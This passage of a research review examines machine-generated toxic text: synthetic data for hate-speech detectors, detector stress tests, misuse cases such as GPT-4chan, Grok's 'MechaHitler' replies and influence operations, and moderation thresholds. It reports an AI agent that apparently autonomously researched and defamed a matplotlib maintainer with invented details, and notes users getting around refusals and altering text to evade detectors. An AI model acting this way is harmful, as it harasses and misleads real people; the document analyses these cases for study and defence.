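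How much real text a moderation tool needs depends on what it has to learn. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, generated about 364,000 posts in which every threat or insult appears equally often with every target. Real data lack this balance, and a model trained on real posts recognised "should be shot" in a post about one group but missed it in a post about Indigenous Australians.

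They then replaced part of a real training set with these posts, keeping the total size constant. When generated text made up 75% of the training data, models that label individual phrases, such as a threat or its target, lost less than 2% of their performance on real posts, while models that give the whole post a single label lost 12%. With no real text, even the phrase-labelling models lost nearly 30%. Evidently, they had learned what ordinary posts look like from the 25% that was real, and could not learn this from the deliberately odd combinations in the generated posts.

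But the mixture improved all the models by 2.5 to 3.4 points on tests with unfamiliar targets and expressions. The same two language models wrote both the test posts and the training posts, so some of this gain may come from familiarity with their style.

### Detectors trained only on generated text

PersonaHate is the strongest evidence that a detector can be trained without human-written examples of hate. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a classifier with only 184 million parameters, on 67,452 of their synthetic texts, balanced between hate and non-hate and nearly balanced across the 34 groups. Its average F1 on four benchmarks was 77.5, compared with 73.6 for OpenAI's moderation service and 78.5 for Cardiff-RoBERTa, a detector trained on 13 existing hate speech data sets.

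However, one of the four benchmarks is also generated. On the three that people wrote, DeBERTa-v3 averaged 73.7 and Cardiff-RoBERTa 77.1, so the gap grows from 1.0 to 3.4 points. Cardiff-RoBERTa may have had an unfair advantage if its 13 training sets overlapped with the benchmarks. DeBERTa-v3's result is still impressive because it was trained without any human-written examples of hate speech, and it is strong evidence against the idea that generated abuse is always too repetitive to be useful.

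Variety seems to be the reason. With 10,000 training texts about five groups, using eight generators instead of one raised the average F1 by 3.9 points. With 2,000 texts, going from one generator and one group to eight generators and 34 groups raised it by 8.1. (The paper attributes a larger gain, 10.2 points, to the number of groups alone, but this appears to compare 2,000 texts with 10,000.)

Language models can also generate training data quickly enough to cover new subjects of hate as they emerge. Zhang and colleagues produced 540 labelled texts on six newer subjects, including masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these texts raised its F1 score on human-written posts about the same subjects from 61.0 to 76.7.

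### Stress tests for detectors

A test set is used to find a detector's mistakes rather than to train it. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), an early generated test set, consists of small tests that each check one ability of a detector. Its sentences were more varied and natural than the template-based sentences of earlier tests.

In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) generated whole comments in context. An agent received a real Reddit thread, a profile with a background and interests, and a strategy such as provoking people with a sensitive subject. Three models, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-Llama 70B and GPT-4o, each wrote 3,000 comments. The researchers used GPT-4o's comments and several existing benchmarks to test four detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and two versions of Meta's LlamaGuard.

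On average, the detectors caught 13.5% of the generated trolling, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% on two existing sets of trolling comments. For more explicit abuse, they caught 31.1% of the generated comments and between 63.2% and 94.4% of those in six existing sets. The generated trolling was about as diverse as human comments. The average distance in meaning between its comments was 0.920, close to the highest figure for a human set, 0.932.

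Subtle hostility is only one of several possible causes of the low detection rates. Lee and colleagues define harm broadly enough to include changing the subject to disrupt a discussion. One example comment likens the usernames of Korean pop stars to those of North Korean hackers. It might well derail the thread, but toxicity classifiers are not designed to catch it. The broad definition can't explain the gap in detection rates between the generated and existing trolling sets, because both sets share the same broad aim.

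Detectors may have missed some of the explicit abuse because it was mild. They caught 46% of the abuse from Llama 3.1, 35% from DeepSeek-Llama and 30% from GPT-4o, which refused many of the requests. Five human annotators confirmed that the trolling was recognisable, and their majority verdict was right for 96 of 100 comments. But half of those comments came from agents instructed to be helpful, which made the trolling easy to distinguish, and the annotators did not rate the explicit abuse.

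The input format may also have affected the results. The researchers placed the title and original post before the comment, so Perspective's 501-character limit might have cut off comments that followed long posts. The study measured only missed abuse, so it can't show how many harmless comments a detector would flag if its developers tuned it to catch the abuse it missed.

### Task, generator and mixture

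Pletenev and colleagues counted insults and found generated abuse repetitive, while Lee and colleagues measured the spread of meanings and found it diverse. Both can be right, because comments that answer threads on many subjects will vary widely in meaning even if they all contain the same swear word. Personas also increased variety in wording, since GPT-4o's vocabulary grew from 4,707 to 6,902 words when it used them. Nobody appears to have trained a detoxifier on text written with personas, which would show whether the added variety solves the problem.

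The tasks also differ in how varied the synthetic data must be. When testing a detector, if ten of a thousand generated comments reveal a weakness, the other 990 do no harm. Moderately varied examples are enough to train a detector because it only has to decide whether a text is toxic. A detoxifier has to find and replace the offensive part of each sentence, so it is likely to fail on any insult missing from its training data.

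Mixing in real text helps because it supplies what the generator leaves out. Li and colleagues kept half of their real data and Calabrese and colleagues needed about a quarter, while Pletenev and colleagues replaced all the human-written abuse. PersonaHate shows that mixing is not always necessary, but it drew on eight generators, whereas each detoxifier learned from only one. Training a detoxifier on the pooled output of the five generators would have been an easy way to test whether the number of generators explains the different results. No experiment has varied the task, the generators and the share of real text together, so their relative importance is uncertain.

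### Releasing the data and the generators

A data set that trains a detector also documents how to write abuse, and a good stress test documents what detectors miss. Researchers have handled this in very different ways:

| Work | Terms of release |
|---|---|
| Moskovskiy and colleagues | Data and code open to anyone |
| Lee and colleagues | Data set open to anyone |
| Zhang and colleagues | Code, personas and a sample of the data, under responsible-use terms |
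| Li and colleagues | Code and models under a research licence |
| Calabrese and colleagues | Data, code and models on request, with a declaration of intent |
| *GPT-HateCheck* | Data and code on request, after review |
| Lyu and colleagues | Data under an agreement, steering vectors withheld |

One argument for openness is that tools for generating abuse are already public, and Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can use the models in their pipeline. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledged that people could misuse their method to spread machine-written hate. They argued that ignoring this risk would not make it go away, and that publication would help people defend minority groups. Open data also let other researchers find wrong labels and rescore the texts with other classifiers now that Perspective is closing.

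Zhang and colleagues also concede that packaging the steps into a pipeline may add to the risk. Generating their texts cost about $120 in fees and took 40 hours on a graphics processor. A determined group could therefore afford to repeat the work, which weakens the argument for secrecy. But a finished pipeline would also let someone with little skill produce hundreds of thousands of texts cheaply. A licence is unlikely to deter an anonymous harasser, and nobody can recall a file once people have copied it.

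A fixed collection of toxic texts is less dangerous than a model that generates them, because existing insults about strangers are of little use against a particular person, while a model can write new ones about anybody. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) makes roughly this distinction in its policy of releasing code, prompts and safety tools, but restricting or withholding models that mainly produce unsafe output when the risk outweighs the benefit.

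Withholding generators also hinders defenders. Someone with only PersonaHate's original texts could not have made the 540 new ones that improved detection of hate about masks and vaccines. Reviewed access is a reasonable compromise for generators if small platforms and researchers outside well-known institutions can pass the review. The case for open release is stronger for ordinary training data, which mostly contain abuse that detectors already recognise.

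Stress tests deserve more caution, because anyone who wants to evade a detector can reuse the comments it misses. Developers could receive those comments before publication, so that they have time to correct their detectors. Publishing a test can also weaken it, because future models may learn from it in training. Lee and colleagues generated new comments partly because language models may have already seen the older benchmarks, and their own data set is now public and open to the same problem.

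## Misuse of models to produce hostile text

Control over tone makes a model's ability to write abuse more useful to harassers. Someone can produce comments in bulk, fit an attack to one person, make it look as if many people wrote it, and match the manners of the forum where it will appear. The evidence for these uses is uneven:

| Added ability | Evidence from real use | Evidence from experiments |
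|---|---|---|
| Volume | Thousands of generated posts or comments in a single operation | Researchers routinely generate hundreds of thousands of toxic texts |
| Tailoring to a target | One well-documented attack, perhaps without a human order | Models imitate individuals from their posts, but the effect of tailored abuse on its targets is untested |
| Many apparent authors | Dozens of accounts posting comments from one source | Readers often mistake generated conversations for human ones |
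| Tone matched to a community | A model trained on a hateful message board and used there | Example posts and fine-tuning can bring toxicity close to the human average |

None of the cases below involves someone requesting abuse at graded strengths. The idea that people misusing models would deliberately choose how hostile the text should be rests mostly on argument so far. For example, a harasser might want comments just mild enough to stay online.

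### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where anonymous users often post racist, antisemitic and misogynist material. Fortune (2022) reported that the training data contained 134.5 million posts. Kilcher then used bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, to post on the same board. The bots wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours and more than 30,000 over several days, according to The Gradient (2022). By Kilcher's own count, reported in Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, the 15,000 were more than a tenth of the board's posts that day.

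That rate is about one post every six seconds. Keeping up would take about 31 people, each typing one post a minute for eight hours a day. The bots' language fitted in well enough to confuse many users at first, but the volume also exposed them, because people noticed that the same apparent visitor from the Seychelles was posting all over the board.

Fine-tuning gave GPT-4chan the board's usual tone. The model had no setting for adjusting its hostility, and Kilcher didn't need one. He put up a website where anyone could chat with the model and released its parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face restricted and then removed access, but by then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and some had posted copies elsewhere. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, points out that Kilcher built it entirely from a public model and a public data set. She counts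 360 signatures on an open letter condemning the release.

Kilcher replied that nobody had shown any actual harm, that he had kept the posting software to himself, and that most websites require a login, which would have stopped his bots. The Gradient article rejected the claim about harm as absurd, comparing it to releasing a malware kit and declaring it safe because no one had yet reported an infection. I think that criticism is right about the downloads, since nobody tracked what more than a thousand strangers did with the model. Kilcher has a better case about the posts, because readers of that board expected such language. Login requirements also limit what the episode can show about other sites, where posting 15,000 comments would require many accounts.

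### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engineers ran ablations on the instructions and blamed three lines for the hostile replies. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending the politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

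The instruction about tone in effect let other users set the level of hostility, because matching the tone of a hateful thread meant writing a hateful reply, even though none of these lines is an instruction to be hateful. xAI reported that Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread instead of answering responsibly or refusing, and that it sometimes ignored its core values to be engaging. This explanation is plausible, since simulated forum users also became more toxic when prompted to take the thread into account.

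xAI blamed old instructions, but that explanation may not be complete. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also added a line to Grok's public instructions about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. According to Fortune (2025), such claims had to be substantiated, and another new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Outsiders can't tell how much the new lines contributed. Elon Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users, which fits the instruction about tone but doesn't explain the Nazi references that Grok sometimes made unprompted.

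A week after the incident, xAI found that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the web when users asked for its surname and came across the "MechaHitler" meme. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that xAI responded with another short edit, telling the model to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

The case is good evidence that a small change to a system prompt can make a public product much more hostile within hours. It does not show that such changes give precise control, since xAI did not want the result and its explanation gives no figures for how often Grok's replies were hateful before and after the update.

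### Comment-writing operations

Companies that host models can see what users ask for, and some publish reports on the accounts they ban. These reports are the best first-hand record of organised misuse, although they cover only the operations that a company catches. Most of these operations were political campaigns in which hostility was one of several elements.

OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a network, probably from China, that attacked the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. The network posted a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film, then used ChatGPT to write hundreds of short comments in English and Urdu to make the video seem popular. Many of the comments expressed shock at the supposed scandal, and a toxicity classifier might well fail to flag them even though they helped to humiliate her. The network also wrote dozens of critical comments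 about a Taiwanese game, then an article claiming that the game had provoked a backlash.

In the Philippines, a marketing company used ChatGPT to write thousands of comments of up to ten words each that praised President Marcos or mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte. On Facebook, it aimed to flood the comment sections under news reports. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) found that most of the comments it traced received no likes, replies or shares, and none received more than nine of any one kind.

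An operation in Argentina came closest to deliberately controlling how hostile its text was. Its members defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest there, and trolled the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for its reporting on him, even under posts about music. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some of their prompts asked for text that would comply with the rules of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The users evidently wanted their comments to stay online, which limits how hostile the comments can be, but OpenAI does not describe them asking for a particular level of hostility.

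Models can also run fake accounts. Anthropic (2025) found a commercial service that used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share real people's posts, based on each account's political persona. A single customer could appear to be many people with consistent opinions. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case in the report, the illicit copying of a model, involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

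#### Harassment of Chinese dissidents

The most serious allegations concern a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to polish progress reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. Its staff insulted dissidents online, spread a false claim that one of them had died, tried to damage their mental health and pressured their families. One report mentioned 300 operators in a single province, and another claimed that teams there had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

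OpenAI could match some of this to real events, such as a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian that spread in August 2023. But a fake obituary takes very little writing, the company couldn't confirm the use of open-weight models, and the posts it found did not appear to come from its own models. The case is therefore strong evidence of organised harassment but much weaker evidence that generated text made it worse.

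The progress reports also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI takes these claims seriously, although the people who made them had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Three of the targeted accounts on X were still active at the end of November 2025, but X had restricted one of them.

### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent appears to have attacked a named person without anyone telling it to. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software matplotlib, had rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and later apologised. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal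 information about him and presented invented details as facts.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and said that the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and that most of their messages to it were five to ten words long. They had told it to answer comments without asking them first, but denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a programming "God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down, and not to be an asshole. It contains no trick for defeating a model's safeguards, and the hostility seems to have followed from an assertive persona and a rejection.

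Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted alone, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person posed as an agent. His evidence for autonomy is a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long, researched posts that appeared too quickly for a human to have written them. However, the operator is unidentified, could have sent instructions at any time, and has released no full record of what the agent did. 404 Media also described the agent as "alleged" and warned that humans had often posed as AI on a social network for agents. It therefore looks much more certain that a machine wrote the text than that no human ordered it.

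The agent's degree of autonomy matters less for misuse than for AI safety, since an operator who wanted such an attack could ask for one. The case adds an example of tailoring, because the agent researched the victim, which is the tedious part of a personal attack. The attack's effect is less clear. Shambaugh called the attack on him "ineffectual" in his first post, but in the follow-up he described personalised harassment as cheap, hard to trace and effective. The second judgement seems to be about what could happen to someone with more to hide or fewer people to defend them.

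### Who asks for toxic text

These cases can't show how many people want hostile text from a model, but ordinary conversations give a better idea. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, used a million conversations that people had with various models on a free website between April and August 2023. Removing non-English conversations and prompts that probably came from scripts left 295,000 conversations. They read a random sample of 500 in which at least one message scored 0.25 or more on OpenAI's moderation service, and traced how the most toxic message in each came about.

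Users had usually demanded or provoked the toxic text, and models very rarely produced it spontaneously. In some conversations the user had only hinted at something toxic, and in others the toxic message was the user's own angry reaction to a refusal or a poor answer. The researchers considered the moderation service's judgment wrong or debatable in 8% of the conversations, such as when it flagged a programmer's question about removing "children", meaning parts of a web page.

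This is good evidence of demand, but the demand is for a wider range of material than harassment. The service's categories include sexual and violent content, and toxicity was especially high in role-play, where users often wanted sexual fantasies. Most of the models were small and lightly restricted, which may have attracted people whose requests ChatGPT had refused. A request also doesn't show what the user did with the answer, and someone who asks a model to insult them like a pirate isn't harassing anybody. Schneider and colleagues conclude that strict regulation seems unnecessary as long as users don't intentionally abuse the models, but whether users will do so is disputed.

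### Whether writing is the bottleneck

Sceptics can point out that people already write abuse quickly and for nothing. An insult takes a few seconds to type, while an account that won't be banned and an audience that will see the post are much harder to get. The argument is easier to assess with a simple formula:

posts that stay up long enough to be seen = the smaller of (posts written) and (accounts × posts per account before a ban)

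A language model lets a harasser post more abuse when the limit is writing time rather than the number of accounts. Suppose a harasser has 20 accounts and each can post ten comments before the platform bans it. One person writing a comment a minute could produce all 200 in a little over three hours, so a model would save time but add no abuse. With 2,000 accounts the limit rises to 20,000 comments, which would take one person 333 hours to write, so a model would make a great difference. Writing time was also the constraint on 4chan, where Kilcher's bots needed no accounts.

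A Russian-linked operation accidentally provided a rare comparison of how far similar posts spread from different accounts. A ChatGPT user generated seven posts with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each under a different account. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably explain the difference. They explain most of it, since the first post had about 2,600 times as many views from about 725 times as many followers. But the posts were not identical, and six are too few to say what caused the rest.

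In its progress reports, the Chinese campaign claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. The campaign employed hundreds of people even though it had access to AI. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told the US television station WPTV that models were "new tools to do the same old job". By then OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, and most of those in its latest report had used ChatGPT to improve existing methods.

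But views and shares are a poor measure of harassment, because a harasser may need to reach only one person. A hundred messages that nobody shares can still drive someone off a platform if that person receives them all. The low engagement in OpenAI's cases is therefore strong evidence against mass persuasion, which needs an audience, but is little help in judging personal attacks.

The work of writing posts and the supply of accounts aren't entirely separate constraints. Moderators can easily remove a hundred copies of one insult, but a hundred differently worded comments from accounts with consistent personalities may last longer. Models could therefore increase the number of posts each account publishes before it is removed, as well as the total number written. The argument is reasonable, but I know of no published measurement of how much longer such accounts survive.

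I find the sceptical case convincing for bulk comments on sites that require accounts, but much less convincing for tailored attacks. A person would have had to spend hours reading about a stranger to write something like the post about Shambaugh, and few people are angry enough to do that over rejected code.

There is little measured evidence of harm from the use of language models to produce hostile text. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* examined 372 studies of language models and harmful text, and found that online harassment had received less attention than toxicity or bias, despite being common. Much of the other evidence is anecdotal. For example, a reader of Shambaugh's blog described deleting a social media page after a stalker used 300 bots to attack it, but nobody has verified the story, and the reader didn't say whether a language model wrote the insults.

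Platforms hold data that could settle much of the dispute. If the effort of writing limited abuse, the number of hostile messages per abusive account should have risen as models improved, and more of the messages should contain details about the target. If the supply of accounts limits abuse, its volume should rise and fall with the number of accounts that escape removal, regardless of what models can do.

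Another test would be whether an operation posts much less after a provider bans it. If it does, the model was doing something the operators couldn't easily replace. In the one case where the sequence of events is fairly clear, the model was not hard to replace. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. By the end of the month, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

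Neither test measures the effect on victims. To measure that, researchers would need to follow people who receive abuse and compare distress, time spent online and decisions to leave between those whose abusers used models and those whose abusers did not. It would be hard to establish whether a person or a model wrote each message, since recipients often can't tell.

### Providers' rules and their limits

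The main American providers forbid harassment in their terms of use, with varying levels of detail. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits bullying and the promotion of discrimination against protected groups. Google's policy of December 2024 bans hate speech, harassment and bullying, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. In its more general policy of January 2025, xAI mainly asked users to obey the law and not to harm people.

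Terms of use bind the customer, while OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the model itself should behave. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. It treats faithfulness as the foundation, within firm boundaries that it sets, and expects models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. Requests for hostile text need a good deal of judgement, because a novelist who wants a convincing bully, a researcher who wants test data and a harasser may all send the same one. Moderators also need models to translate and classify abuse that somebody else wrote, which the 2025 versions of the Model Spec generally allowed.

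Schneider and colleagues argue that model providers refuse harmless requests to protect themselves, and that models should be more lenient when a user explicitly asks for toxic content. This is sensible when the user is the only reader, but it is a bad rule for comments about a third person, who has not asked for them.

Models enforce the rules only partly. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but OpenAI mentions no refusal when the same user asked it to edit reports on harassment, perhaps because each request looked like ordinary editing. Users can also sometimes get around refusals, and banned users return. The people behind the Philippine comments tried to do so several times.

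Monitoring is also weaker when customers split their work between providers. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent was doing. Each might have seen only unremarkable requests about code and perhaps one angry blog post.

Rules are hardest to enforce once people can download a model, because the developer can't see what users generate or suspend their access. Hugging Face could disable its own page for GPT-4chan but not the copies on other people's computers. When someone runs such a model privately, the moderators of the site where the abuse appears are the first outsiders who have a chance to stop it.

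## Moderating hostile text written by models

On a large platform, a comment may pass through five steps. A classifier scores it, and software compares the score with a threshold. Depending on the result, the platform publishes the comment, hides it or shows it to fewer people. Human reviewers check some of these decisions, and an author can usually appeal if the platform hides their comment.

The classifier's score and the platform's threshold depend on hostile text resembling the training data more than reviewers or appeals do. The classifier learned from old comments, and the platform probably chose its threshold by counting mistakes on a sample of them. If models express hostility in different words, the scores change but the threshold stays the same. Reviewers may recognise unfamiliar hostility, but they mostly see comments that the classifier has flagged or users have reported. Appeals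 can restore harmless comments that were removed, but they do little about hostile comments that nobody noticed.

Platform rules often take the author's intention into account too. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025) describes a gap between such rules and what detection models can do. Generated text widens that gap because the relevant intention is that of whoever ran the model, and it may not show in the text.

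### HateBench

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of detectors on generated hate speech. The researchers sent simple requests about 34 identity groups to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four smaller open-weight models, and worded some of the requests to discourage refusals. Three of them labelled the 11,016 responses using the United Nations definition of hate speech. After they discarded refusals, 7,838 samples remained, of which 3,641 were hateful.

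They then ran eight detectors on the samples. The table gives F1 scores for the best four, averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes. The last column is for posts that people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Detector | All generated text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
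| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |

The published figures imply that Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's text to 0.621 on GPT-4's because it wrongly flagged more non-hateful samples, not because it missed more hate. It correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful samples but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, wrongly flagging about 390 of 726. Given those errors, an F1 of 0.621 means it caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful samples, compared with about 94% of GPT-3.5's. A forum using Perspective would have let through very little of GPT-4's hate, but it would have removed a lot of harmless text.

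Shen and colleagues attribute the detectors' difficulty with GPT-4's text partly to profanity, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful samples and 17% of GPT-3.5's, often as emphasis in a compliment. They also found GPT-4's text harder to read and more varied in vocabulary. The swearing may not be typical of GPT-4 in ordinary use. When Becker and colleagues repeated the study, they noticed that prompts designed to overcome refusals produced profanity even in harmless answers. One detector, TweetHate, however, scored almost the same on both models' text.

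All eight detectors did better on the generated text as a whole than on the human posts. This result counts somewhat against the argument in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) that generated text often falls outside what classifiers learned from human writing. The simple requests probably made the generated text easier to classify. A model that answers a direct question about a group tends to write complete sentences with an obvious target, while a real post may be a fragment of an argument that makes little sense on its own.

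Shen and colleagues also showed that people can deliberately alter generated hate speech so that detectors miss it.

The six generators are now old, and newer ones are harder to test. Becker and colleagues reran the detectors on the original samples and found similar overall results. They concluded that detection is still worse for newer models, including GPT-5. But GPT-5-nano wrote no hate speech for them, so the only possible errors on its text were false alarms, and it is unknown whether detectors would catch hate speech from that model. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the new texts, and it agreed with human labels on 87.6% of a 900-text sample. Using it may have favoured OpenAI's own moderation service, which ranked first on those texts.

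The replication also shows that the threshold with the best average performance can be a very poor choice for the people moderators are trying to protect. Shen and colleagues did not publish their thresholds, so Becker and colleagues chose the ones that gave each detector its highest F1. Among texts about gay people, Perspective then correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose author was glad to be gay. The original results did not have this problem.

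### Subtler hostility and newer models

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) comes closer to testing graded hostility. Su and colleagues took 4,745 hateful posts from existing collections and used language models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, to express the same positions in three progressively subtler ways. Twelve detectors caught an average of 76.8% of the original posts, but only 43.5%, 32.9% and 21.2% of the three rewritten sets. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did better than most, but its detection rate fell from 91.6% to 49.8%.

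Some of those misses are reasonable. Three annotators checked a sample, and a majority judged that a reader could infer the hostile position in 85% of the first set of rewrites, 76% of the second and 64% of the third. On the subtlest set, GPT-5-mini was therefore closer to human judgement than its score suggests. Su and colleagues also measured only misses, so a detector that flagged every text would have scored 100%. This omission is serious because detectors did worst on politics and social class, where hostility can closely resemble an ordinary argument about policy. A platform that tuned its detector to this test might start removing ordinary policy arguments too.

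Lowering the threshold may not solve the problem, because the detectors that missed most of the generated trolling in the study by Lee and colleagues already used a threshold of only 0.2. No published test appears to cover hostile text from the strongest models of late 2026.

### Graded hostility and a single threshold

An invented example shows how greater volume and poorer detection can together increase the number of toxic comments a detector misses. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 50,000 (5%) are toxic. Its detector finds 80% of these and misses 10,000. Someone then adds 50,000 generated hostile comments, of which the detector finds only half. The detector now misses 35,000 in total. If it had found 80% of the new comments too, it would have missed 20,000, so 10,000 of the 25,000 extra misses come from the added volume and 15,000 from poorer detection.

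The site could lower its threshold. Suppose that the detector originally flagged 2% of the 950,000 harmless comments, and that the lower threshold raises this to 5% while finding 90% of the human toxic comments and 70% of the generated ones:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Human toxic comments missed | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Generated hostile comments missed | 25,000 | 15,000 |
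| Harmless comments flagged | 19,000 | 47,500 |

The site catches 15,000 more hostile comments but also flags 28,500 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the site does with flagged comments, since deleting a harmless comment silences its author, while sending it to a reviewer takes some time.

Even with a lower threshold, a site still scores comments one at a time, which is a poor way to deal with mild hostility. Suppose 30 generated replies sneer at the same transport planner. Each scores 0.5 on a site with a threshold of 0.8, and a reviewer who saw only one would probably leave it up. If the thread already had 100 comments, ten of them hostile, the new replies raise the hostile share from 10% to 31%. The planner may well stop answering questions, even though no single reply broke a rule.

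A platform has to count across comments to notice this, for example by tracking how many hostile replies one person receives in an hour. A high count is not proof that models wrote the replies, because a minister who has just cancelled a popular bus route will also receive many angry replies from real people.

#### Thresholds on a real platform

Hate speech is much rarer on real platforms than in most test sets, which makes a detector's threshold harder to choose. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had trained native speakers label them. Only 0.29% were hateful. If a detector found 80% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, in a million tweets it would flag 2,320 correctly and about 19,900 wrongly. With the same error rates on HateBench, where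 46% of the samples are hateful, about 97% of its flags would be correct.

No threshold gave both few misses and few false alarms in any of the eight languages studied. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found much of the hate speech but also raised a great many false alarms. The most common mistake was to flag offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group.

The detectors were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2% of all tweets, so reviewers could find hateful tweets far faster by starting there than by reading at random. But the tweets predate ChatGPT, and the ranking might be less useful for generated text that scores in the middle of the range.

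### Human review and limits on reach

Tonneau and colleagues used the ranking to simulate human review, with reviewers starting with tweets that have both high hate scores and many early likes, replies and shares. With the number of moderators the company reported, reviewers would prevent about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English, or 7.9% for all eight languages. These estimates assume a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, and a slower review process than platforms probably use.

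In practice, Twitter did much less. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. After adjusting for other differences, Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter was 29 percentage points more likely to remove a scam than a neutral tweet, but hardly more likely to remove hate speech. They conclude that hate speech stays online more because of how the company chooses to spend its money than because of the limits of the technology. The evidence on scams supports this conclusion, although scams may also be easier to recognise.

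Reviewing popular posts first is a sensible way to reduce how many people see hate speech, but it works poorly against targeted harassment. A threat that only its target reads would be near the bottom of the reviewers' list. Generated comments would often be there too, because they tend to attract almost no engagement, as in the operations that OpenAI exposed.

A platform can show a borderline comment to fewer people instead of deleting it. Tonneau and colleagues favour this because it reduces exposure while preserving free expression, and it costs little because software can do it. They found no sign that Twitter was using it against violent hate speech, which attracted at least as much early engagement as comparable tweets. The main risk to legitimate speech is secrecy, since an author may never learn why nobody answers. Reducing a comment's audience also does nothing for the planner unless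 the platform limits the notifications too.

### Retrained detectors and language models as moderators

Developers can retrain detectors on generated text, and in the PersonaHate experiments a few hundred fresh examples helped with new subjects of hate. Because each generation of models may write differently, developers have to keep labelling new examples and then resetting the detector's threshold. Pletenev and colleagues found that models reuse a small stock of insults, so training a detector on examples from a single model may do little to help it detect hostile text from the next one. Jigsaw is closing Perspective, so sites that use it have to replace their detector anyway.

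Retraining can also make detectors less fair. Shen and colleagues found that "gay" affected the decisions of three detectors more than any other word they measured. If developers add thousands of hateful texts about a group to the training data without adding as many harmless ones, they may strengthen the detectors' association between the group and hate, which would lead to more comments being removed when people mention their own identity.

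Language models can moderate text without retraining. A platform can put its rules in the prompt and change them quickly. Joh and colleagues found that small models make this cheap. However, different models can classify the same text very differently.

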